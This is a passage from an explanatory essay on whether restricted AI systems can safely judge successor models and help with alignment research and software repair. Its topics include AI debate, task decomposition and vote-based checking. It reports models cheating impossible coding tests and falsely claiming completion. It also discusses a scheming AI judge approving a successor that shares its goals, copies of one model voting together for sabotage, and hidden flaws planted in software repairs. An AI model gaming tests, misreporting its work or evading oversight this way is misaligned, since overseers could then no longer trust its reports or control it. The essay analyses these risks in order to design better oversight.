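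Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why mistakes by AI may be harder to catch than mistakes by people. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and methods for aligning a superintelligence might depend on ideas that people can't understand.

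Bowkis and colleagues argue that current models already present bad work as good, citing figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time. These cases were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. They show that models sometimes mislead without any long-term plan, but they can't show how many subtler errors reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment that measures this, so their argument is largely conceptual.

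### Ten papers with one flaw

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is careful. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do, so if that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Suppose that each of ten papers has a 0.1 probability of wrongly clearing a scheming agent. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if the shared theory has a 0.05 probability of being false, and every paper would be wrong if it were, the probability that all ten are wrong is at least 0.05, which is 500 million times higher. Each paper can still have a 0.1 error rate, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time can't tell whether the errors are independent. Ten more papers based on the same theory would not bring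 the probability below 0.05.

The effect on the decision is easier to see with a starting estimate. Suppose the developers initially think the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and that a safe agent would always pass. Let q be the probability that a scheming agent would pass every test. After it has passed them all, the probability that it is scheming is

q / (1 + q)

With one paper, q is 0.1 and the risk is about 9 percent. With ten independent papers, the risk is about one in ten billion. With ten papers that share the flaw, it is still about 5 percent, so the nine extra papers cut the risk by less than half.

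Such connections can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. For example, suppose papers A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and paper C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three are then independent, yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relies on the assumption that it can't may be wrong at once.

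Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share parameters and training data. A laboratory could use models from several developers, though these are trained on much of the same text. It could also base its assessment on a few decisive papers, whose connections would be easier to trace. But if an agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice.

### Training and testing the judge

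Better interfaces and more careful human reviewers would help, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they would be enough. They see two main ways to train an agent for tasks that people judge badly. One is to train it on a related task that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over, which is called generalisation. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the wrong thing. To find out whether its skill has carried over, people also need a way to judge the new experiment, which was the original difficulty.

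The other way is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI, for example through debates or by dividing a question into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still call for judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no satisfactory way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated. They point to Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

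Most of the research they propose uses questions with known answers:

- Give people a task that only an expert can judge, and see whether AI help lets non-experts reach the expert's verdict.
- Give an agent the notes and code from the middle of a research project that finished after its training data ends, and compare its next steps with what the researchers did.
- Ask agents to forecast sets of related events, which tests whether they handle connected probabilities correctly.
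- Have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much those studies preserve. People would then have less to read and fewer connections to trace.

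Carlsmith suggests similar tests for conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. They could also train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it to forecast what happened next. Passing such tests would not prove that an AI can assess its successor, because the most important errors may be of a kind nobody thought to plant. Failing would be more informative, because if people with AI help can't find planted errors in ordinary papers, a laboratory has little reason to rely on the same method when deciding whether to release a powerful model.

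### The influence of a verdict

Like the offline adviser at the hospital, an AI judge that can only print "deploy" or "do not deploy" has only as much influence as people give its answers. If a company's board always follows the verdict, the judge in effect decides whether to release a system that may soon run in millions of copies.

If people already accept an AI judge's verdicts, that should count as opportunity. Carlsmith lists manipulating people among a scheming AI's rogue options, but this judge would not need to manipulate anyone further. It could approve a successor that shares its goals, and that successor would have all the affordances the judge lacks.

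One objection is that this makes the term too broad. People rely on smoke alarms, and a faulty one can get them killed, but nobody would call a smoke alarm powerful. Relying on something indeed doesn't by itself give it opportunity. A smoke alarm has no goals, so it can't use people's trust to achieve anything, whereas a scheming judge could. Bowkis and colleagues describe a failure closer to the faulty alarm, in which people rely on a judge that is honest but wrong. A more secure sandbox would not prevent either kind of harm, since both occur when people act on the judge's report.

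The judge's influence depends on how often its verdict changes the decision. If a board would have reached the same decision without it in 95 cases out of 100, the judge changes only five. That may be reassuring if the judge makes random mistakes, but much less so if it is scheming, because it might need only one release to achieve its aims.

A laboratory can limit this influence by letting the judge block a release but not approve one. A false "safe" verdict then has no effect unless people independently reach the same conclusion. The judge could still reject every successor that might replace it, but people can investigate a series of refusals, and the main harm until then is delay. This arrangement is harder to maintain when there is a lot of evidence. If the judge reads 10,000 papers and the board reads only the judge's ten-page summary, the board's approval is hardly independent. The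 judge's opportunity has grown because people understand less of the evidence, even though its permissions are the same.

### Does a judge need dangerous knowledge?

Some people argue that restrictions of this kind miss the main danger, because any AI able to do alignment research well would have a dangerous mind. Yudkowsky bases his argument on what the AI would have to understand. He had mentioned AI code and human psychology to Ngo, and in a later passage that Carlsmith quotes, he adds game theory, computer security and detailed thinking about how AI could fail. An AI that wanted to escape human control would need much the same knowledge. Yudkowsky says an AI used to make people more intelligent would need to understand only biology, though he thinks this use would probably be fatal too.

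His claim is more plausible for a judge than for many other alignment researchers. To estimate whether a new model could escape from a laboratory's computers, a judge has to know how the laboratory protects them. An agent doesn't need that knowledge to reduce a small model's tendency to agree with users.

In an appendix on this concern, Carlsmith accepts that alignment research covers more dangerous topics than narrower kinds of science do, and he counts this in favour of plans that use AI only for the narrower kinds. He objects that those plans generally require long restraint and, except for brain emulation, produce researchers who are slow and can't be copied. He adds that leading models have already been trained on internet text covering these topics, so producing a model without that knowledge would require a very different kind of training. He concludes that the extra risk of using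 such models for alignment research is worth taking.

This is a good answer to the worry about what models know, but a weaker one to the worry about what they practise. A model that has read about computer security may be much less dangerous than one that has spent months looking for weaknesses in its own developers' controls. Carlsmith grants that alignment research might require models to engage with these topics substantially more. A laboratory can reduce the risk by giving different parts of the assessment to separate copies that keep no memory between tasks. The copy that reviews honesty tests doesn't need to see the security plans, though the copy that combines the results will learn more than the others.

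### Does research require reflection on one's aims?

Soares has a different reason for thinking that alignment research requires a dangerous mind. Holden Karnofsky, who had written a series of essays on AI risk, summarised it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They considered a deliberately mild way of building an automated researcher. Developers train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text. They then use perhaps ten further training episodes to make it act exactly as a particular alignment researcher, Alice, would act. Both men agree that a fully faithful imitation of Alice should be safe, but Soares expects the actual result to be either dangerous or useless, for the following reasons:

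1. Important research takes the model beyond anything in its training data. It might finish decoding every neuron in a network, for example, and have no instructions for what to do next.
2. To continue as Alice would, it has to ask what it is trying to achieve and why.
3. This kind of reflection is hard to separate from reconsidering its larger goals, so those goals may change.
4. Habits such as removing obstacles and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so the model learns them easily and they carry over well to new situations. Avoiding obviously dangerous actions depends on particular human values, so it is harder to learn and carries over less reliably.

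One commenter on the discussion gave the example of an AI asked to work out corrigibility, which roughly means making AI systems accept correction and shutdown. If the AI discovered that corrigibility was impossible as first defined, a good researcher in its place would ask why people wanted it and how else they could get what they wanted. An AI that applies the same habit to its own instructions will tend to look for loopholes. The commenter thought this was a real problem but gave it much less weight than Soares does. Another commenter objected that leading scientists don't seem to have reflected unusually much on their aims.

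Soares was about 85 percent confident in his view, largely from imagining an argument in which one side proposes training data that would make the model safe and the other looks for a way it could still go wrong. He admitted that the scenarios were invented and that people would struggle to agree on which were the most far-fetched. Karnofsky thought the danger was possible but much less likely. He thought an AI could do excellent alignment research while remaining "dumb in many ways" and not especially reflective.

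Karnofsky also suggested that Soares should become less confident if AIs trained with roughly the methods then in use became the main contributors to papers comparable to respectable alignment research, while still reasoning badly in other areas and causing no disaster. Soares replied that such papers might not be clear evidence, because he considers much of the existing research hopeless.

The experiments of 2026 don't settle whether doing alignment research would change an AI's goals. Agents succeeded on measurable alignment failures without any sign of the change Soares fears, but he was talking about research that requires new ideas. On open questions, Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to rethink their approach. This gives some support to Soares's claim that good research requires reflection, but it does not show that reflecting on a project would change an AI's own goals.

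A judge would need some reflection of this kind, because it has to keep asking whether a test measures what people care about. But it can question the purpose of a test without questioning its own purpose. Carlsmith makes the related point that alignment research has a long-term aim, but each AI that contributes to it may only need to complete a short task. That fits a system that reviews one experiment, but less so one that oversees the safety of several generations of AI. A laboratory that wants to avoid the danger therefore has a reason to keep the judge's tasks short.

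### Checking an answer and finding one

Even if the judge is safe to use, people still need to know whether to believe it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano rejects the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. He says that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in virtually every field. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check the answer.

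Yudkowsky's counterexample is his own dispute with Christiano. In another passage that Carlsmith quotes, he says effective altruists had spent ten years arguing about which of the two to believe. Both men are human and, he believes, honest, yet people still could not tell who was right. He expects it to be even harder to check the claims of an alien mind that may be lying.

The dispute is good evidence that people find it hard to judge broad predictions about alignment, but weaker evidence that they find it hard to judge individual research results. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky himself seems to make an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because people can see whether the results are good. Christiano accepts that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, because companies can build valuable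 products without solving alignment and so may not discover their mistakes in time. He also agrees with the claim in *AGI Ruin* that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks people can learn something useful from experiments before then. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about the final decision to deploy than about the research that leads up to it.

A verdict that a model is dangerous is also easier to check than a verdict that it is safe. An AI that judges a new model dangerous can point to evidence, such as a test in which the model tried to copy itself to an outside computer, and people can repeat the test. If it judges the model safe, the claim covers every situation in which the model will be used, and no single test can confirm that. Developers can therefore look for faults with an AI they don't fully trust, because they can check each fault it reports.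 When it reports none, they have to judge how good it is at finding faults and whether it would report all the ones it found.

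## Research divided into small checked pieces

If people could break all safety research into pieces as easy to check as a single reported fault, no single system would need to see or do much. One copy of a model might read one experiment log while another checks one line of a proof, and people or ordinary software would combine the results. No copy would need a network connection, a budget or a view of the whole project. This is the main reply to the premise that useful work requires high opportunity.

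### Large projects from short tasks

Ought, a research organisation that studied how machine learning could help with careful reasoning, used a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition* to suggest how much short tasks might achieve. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can give up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, and the copies work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Together they can add 25 hours of work. If each copy can call on 100 more, the next layer adds 2,500 hours and a third adds 250,000, or about 125 years of full-time work, even though no one works for more than 15 minutes.

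Christiano's plan for training AI this way is called iterated amplification. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained the steps on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. They then train another model to imitate the person and the first model solving a larger problem together. By repeating this, they aim for one model that can do the work of a very large team. The plan is attractive because each round of training starts from work that a person did with help, so people have some idea of what the model is learning.

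In the fifteenth disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano forecasts that early systems will combine skills learned from short tasks in large projects. This supports the idea that large achievements can come from small tasks. It gives less support to restriction, because it concerns how systems learn rather than how much access they will have. A model that learned from five-minute exercises could still run a factory. Christiano also expects people to do less of the work in these projects over time, which would leave fewer of them to check how the pieces fit together.

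Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a whole economy along similar lines in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured advanced AI as a growing range of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Developing new AI would itself become a set of services. Progress could then be very fast without any single system pursuing broad goals of its own.

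### What Ought learned from people

Ought tested the idea on people before language models were good enough to take part. In one experiment, programmers took short turns at coding puzzles, and each had to continue from what earlier programmers had left. Dividing a puzzle this way was less efficient than giving it to one person. Handovers obviously take time. If a programmer spends ten minutes of a 15-minute turn understanding other people's notes, only five are left for the puzzle. Better notes or different puzzles might have helped, so the experiment doesn't show that such work can't be divided. Because copies of a model are cheap, the inefficiency would matter less for AI, unless a rival is working on the same problem without dividing it.

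Ought (2020) then studied whether people could check an argument when each of them saw only one step. The experiment used film reviews by Roger Ebert:

1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false.
2. The expert supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review.
3. A second expert chose quotations that might rebut each step.
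4. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the others. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and others saw one subclaim and its quotations.
5. The argument passed only if every step passed.

Reviews could be up to about 5,000 characters long, but each judge could read at most about 600 characters of evidence. Ought reports no time limit.

With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance, so the small pieces were useful. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. With a different rule for combining the ratings, only 60 percent of the claims that passed were true. Arguments with subclaims did not do clearly better than those with quotations alone, although the approach depends on extra layers helping. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments,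 and Ought asks readers to interpret the results cautiously.

Some of the errors came from dividing the work into small pieces. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotations from the review seemed to support this because they described the activists as "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review made clear that the activists were older, and that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation conveyed this. A judge could therefore reason well about the quotations they were shown and still get the wrong answer.

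Requiring every step to pass also makes it hard for true claims to be accepted. If judges approve each sound step 80 percent of the time, independently of the other steps, they will approve all four steps of a sound argument only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴), which is close to the 10 in 24 that Ought found.

EleutherAI, a research group, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. At the simplest level, the model got 66 percent right when it worked in steps and 15 percent when it answered directly. With three levels of brackets, it got 17 percent right in steps and under 2 percent directly. Working in steps helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly as levels were added because a single wrong step made the final answer wrong.

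### A million moves without an error

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of s steps succeeds with probability pˢ. At 99 percent reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

Small steps make errors easy to correct, because several copies of a model can do the same step and vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

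They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Each call to the model received the strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position. Software repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the only competition comes from a single wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

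With p at 99 percent and k at 3, about one step in a million goes wrong. The 100-step task then succeeds 99.99 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. A million-step task succeeds about 36 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of four votes raises this to 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error using a lead of three and a model more reliable than the one in this example.

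The puzzle is much less like research than its length suggests. The prompt already contained a strategy that solves it. Every step had one right answer, which a program could have calculated, and all the model needed to know about the work so far was the position of 20 disks. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (thinking of a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they tested only execution. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the models chose how to divide the problem. Research includes long stretches of execution, such as running the same test on a thousand versions of a model, and voting could help there immediately.

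The paper also argues that dividing a task makes AI safer, because each call can have a narrow purpose and a very limited view of the world, small models can do most of the work, and separate agents would find it harder to collude. This is convincing as an account of what each call can do. A model that sees only three pegs and some disks gets no information about its developers' security and can change only the next move.

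### When the voters share a mistake

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer to a particular step 60 percent of the time and the right answer the other 40 percent. If voting stops once one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time. If the required lead is ten, the extra votes reduce that to less than 2 percent.

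Even the Towers of Hanoi had steps that were unusually difficult for the model, for no apparent reason. One of them took 18 rounds of voting. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. Both were wrong on far more when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. They reduced the number by discarding both kinds of answer, since rambling was often a sign of confusion. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) was wrong. They suggest that rewording the question for each vote might make the errors more independent.

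Rewording would not help if every copy had learned the same false theory of how AI systems behave, or if the model were scheming. Copies of a scheming model could all vote for the same act of sabotage without communicating, because each would reach the same conclusion from the same information. Small steps offer some protection, since a copy that sees very little may be unable to tell whether sabotage at that point would achieve anything. But research questions usually need more background than a puzzle move, and more background makes it easier for the copy to work out how its answer will be used.

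### A flaw that nobody can find

Voting and spot checks both assume that someone who looks at a bad step can see that it is bad, which isn't true of some arguments. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running into this problem while testing AI debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a human judge. The debaters break their arguments into smaller claims until they reach a disputed claim that the judge can decide. The judge never has to follow the whole argument, because the honest debater should be able to lead them to the flaw in the other debater's argument.

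People played the debaters in these tests, and many of the questions were about physics. Dishonest debaters often built arguments that both sides knew were wrong, though neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments and explain how to make one. The dishonest debater asserts a series of relevant subclaims, each of which is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such subclaims are all true is about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰), assuming they are independent. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a false claim, but the debater who wrote it doesn't know which one.

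Prime numbers provide a cleaner example. Suppose a very large number is the product of two different primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without finding either factor. A dishonest debater insists that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. To identify it, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which no known method for ordinary computers can do in a reasonable time. Even a judge who could somehow fully check 50 ranges would miss the false claim 95 percent of the time.

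Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments worried them more because honest arguments can look the same. An honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake in it somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, and that this problem limits iterated amplification as well as debate.

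They also point out that experts often know things they can't lay out in steps for a layperson. They may rely on concepts that took years to learn, or on a feeling for which ideas tend to work. If the best reason to run an alignment experiment is such a judgement, a laboratory may be unable to divide that judgement into pieces that restricted systems and ordinary reviewers can check.

### Making the debater locate the error

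Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which a hidden flaw no longer helps the dishonest side. The two AI debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
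4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process continues until a person can judge what is left.

The prover gets a reward for correctly saying whether the estimator is too high or too low, and the reward is larger when the error is larger. In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9 percent chance of being true and say that exactly one is false, so the answer as a whole must be wrong. To beat this estimate, the prover would have to know which range contains the factor, and it doesn't know that either.

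Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win on average against any estimator, provided that the prover can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from profiting on average, using a comparable amount of computation, even when the argument is unstable and nobody can find the flaw. This second result holds only if the prover makes a small number of subclaims at a time. By the formula in their proof, going from five subclaims to ten multiplies the limit on the estimator's work by about 65,000, so a debate about 1,000 ranges would have to divide them over several rounds.

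An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts lead only to small doubts about its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. In one example, two thirds of the studies of a drug have favourable results. Flaws would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if a conclusion needs 100 subclaims all to be true, ρ is 100. If one subclaim is false and nobody knows which, each has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but the argument is certain to fail.

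Stability matters because the proof guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d measures how many times the argument is divided. If d is 3, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100. For delicate arguments, a reward this small would provide almost no training signal.

The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish a true argument from a false one when both are unstable. A laboratory would be less likely to believe an obfuscated safety argument, but it might also be unable to confirm a correct one. The proof also assumes that people judge the final small claims correctly. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which used a wrong definition of stability. The result is mathematical, and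 it is still unknown whether arguments about AI alignment are stable.

### Many services, one agent

Even if every piece of the work is sound, the pieces together may have a great deal of opportunity. Carlsmith raised this objection to relying on specialised systems in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, arguing that a well-coordinated set of them can act as one general agent. At the hospital from the first section, one model might find flaws in the records software, another write repairs, a third decide what to install and a fourth install it. Although each has a narrow job, together they have a plan and administrator rights on a live network, just like the single model in the riskiest setting. If the model that decides what to install is misaligned, it can act through the others.

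How serious this is depends on what connects the pieces. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, a short loop of ordinary code passed each position to the next call. The code had no goals and could not change the strategy. If a model divides the task instead, it has to see the whole problem, assign the work and read the results, which gives it far more opportunity than the models it directs. Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked this way, with a main agent in charge of subagents.

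People could coordinate the work, but that would limit its pace. A person who needs five minutes to assign a piece and review the result can handle about 100 pieces in an eight-hour day, so a project with 10,000 pieces a day would need about 100 people. Competition would push developers to automate the coordination, and Drexler's services could then turn into the kind of agent he thought unnecessary. Using many systems does not make this inevitable, since a laboratory can use a fixed program to coordinate them wherever it knows the steps in advance.

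The models working on separate pieces can't be relied on to notice a bad plan. A model that writes one function or cleans one dataset may have no way to tell that the finished product will help another system escape. That product has the same influence on the world whether one system made it or a thousand did, so someone has to inspect what the pieces make together.

### Which research divides well

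Carlsmith wants to start by automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Much of this research can be split into small pieces. A program can check a formal proof one line at a time. Separate copies of a model can each test a different training method in their own sandboxes, as long as the laboratory scores the results on data the copies have never seen. A bad idea then spoils only one run. Software repair can also be split into stages, and tests can check several of them.

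Whether a task suits division depends partly on how much one undetected error could change the result. Suppose a laboratory gives 10,000 records of a model's conversations to 10,000 restricted copies of another model and asks how often the first model flatters its users. If the copies mislabel 2 percent of the records, the estimate moves by 2 percentage points at most. If the laboratory instead asks whether the model ever tried to escape, one mislabelled record could make the answer wrong, even though the copies have the same records and affordances as before.

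Conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, is hard to split into small pieces, and so is the work of deciding what to study next, even when the studies are experiments. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could see the whole project and still dropped their most ambitious ideas within hours. A copy that saw only one failed test would have been even less likely to notice that the test was too small. Whoever makes these decisions has to read widely across the project but doesn't need permission to run the experiments or release the results.

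## Finding and repairing software flaws

Software repair provides more evidence than any other safety use about how much access an AI needs. This is because people who repair software already divide the work into pieces and check most of them, and AI systems have recently taken over many of those pieces.

Repairing software flaws helps against rogue AI because a system that wants to copy itself, steal money or control machines outside its laboratory usually has to break into other computers. Each flaw that people repair before the system can exploit it removes one way in. In Carlsmith's comparison with the dishonest employee, repairs lower the chance of getting away with misconduct, whatever the system wants. They also protect against human attackers.

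### Five stages

Suppose the hospital's records software opens scanned images with an open-source library, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. The library sets aside 64 bytes of memory for each image's title but never checks the title's length. A longer title spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may be able to take control of the computer. To remove the flaw, somebody has to find it, confirm that an attack works, write and test a repair, and install it on every machine that uses the library.

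| Stage | Least access that suffices | Can people check the output before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | A copy of the source code, offline | Yes, for each flaw the model reports; no, for flaws it misses or withholds |
| Confirm it | A sandbox in which to run and attack a copy of the program | Yes, by repeating the attack |
| Write a repair | The source code and the confirmed attack | Yes, by reading the repair and then testing it |
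| Test the repair | A sandbox with the program's usual tests | Mostly; the tests may miss a new flaw |
| Install it on live systems | Authority to change those systems, which an ordinary update program can hold | Partly, by trying it first on a copy or on a few machines |

An engineer who distrusts the model can still check the middle stages. For example, the model supplies an image with an overlong title, and the engineer opens it on a test machine to see whether the program crashes. The repair may be a single line of code that rejects titles over 64 bytes. After the repair, the same image should no longer crash the program, and ordinary images should still open.

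These checks can pass a repair that fixes the reported flaw but introduces another that existing tests don't cover. A scheming model might write such a repair on purpose. An open-source program's maintainers can read a one-line repair closely, but a 300-line rewrite would give such a model more places to hide a flaw.

Even a model with little access can produce dangerous output. Attackers would pay for a list of unrepaired flaws, so a laboratory has to guard the list as well as the model. The attacks used to confirm a flaw are dangerous too. The security company Trail of Bits warns that a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, may not contain an agent this good at hacking. Separate hardware with no network connection is safer.

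### A contest without human help

In the AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams tried to automate every step of finding and repairing software flaws except installing the repairs. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the contest for two years and held the final in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, explains that teams had to build fully autonomous systems. During the final, nobody could point a system to a promising file or correct a bad repair.

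DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results of a contest in which seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of real software for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. An organisation that ran only one of the systems should expect lower figures. Because the organisers had planted the flaws, they could count the nine that every system missed, but a company scanning its own code would not know how many it had missed.

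Each success cost about $152, whether it was proof of a flaw, a repair or a correct judgement of an existing report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. The rest went on other computing, because the systems combined AI with older ways of testing software.

The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. They produced repairs for 11, all in Java programs. They repaired none of the six in C, a language in which memory errors like the one in the image library are common. Six is a small number, and the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. But natural flaws may be harder to repair than planted ones.

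After the final, teams could win further prizes for using their systems on software that people rely on. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, by March 2026.

### Reports arrive faster than repairs

In April 2026, Anthropic began a much larger effort, Project Glasswing. The company had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software first. Within weeks, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

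Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where repairs have fallen far behind reports of flaws. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent to be real. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports and knew of 629 repairs, about 12 percent of the number reported.

In May the share was only 6 percent. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, reproduces the totals for 22 May, which were 1,596 reports and 97 repairs. Over the next 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three repairs a day, so the number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even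 if Anthropic sent them nothing more.

These sums are rough. Maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest reports, and they sometimes release repairs without announcing them. No outside firm had checked 3,225 of the reports, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also stopped counting many duplicates in November. But Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired when the maintainers release a repair, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

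In May, Anthropic put the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks. But Glasswing was then only six weeks old, and maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The average therefore leaves out the flaws that take months to repair.

At first, outsiders could confirm little of this. In June, the security company VulnCheck found only 27 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public records, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories. Anthropic has since published details of many more. For flaws that must stay secret, it publishes a digital fingerprint of its findings, so people can later check the details against it.

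### Too few people to repair them

The delays come mostly from a shortage of people. Anthropic says that human checking is the slowest step in its own process, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers can't rely on the model's ranking alone to decide which reports to handle first. When people reviewed 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent were as serious as rated.

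OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began in May 2026 and puts more emphasis on repair. Its main tool, Codex Security, looks for flaws in a customer's code, tests them in isolation and proposes repairs, while people decide which changes to apply. By late June it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had marked over 500,000. OpenAI gives no error rate for the software's count, so the human reviewers' count is safer to rely on.

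How quickly flaws are repaired depends heavily on who owns the code. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then Anthropic had spent a few months scanning open-source projects with a stronger model, but it knew of only 97 repairs to the flaws it had reported. Anthropic explains that the customers were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Those volunteers would not have more time to make repairs if the AI had more access.

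Some projects therefore supply people along with the AI. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with Trail of Bits, security engineers check the AI's findings and repairs before maintainers see them. In the first week, they proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a similar approach at the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP. An engineer there gave maintainers a way to reproduce each AI finding and let them decide whether it was a security flaw, an ordinary bug or a mistake.

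### The race to repair PHP

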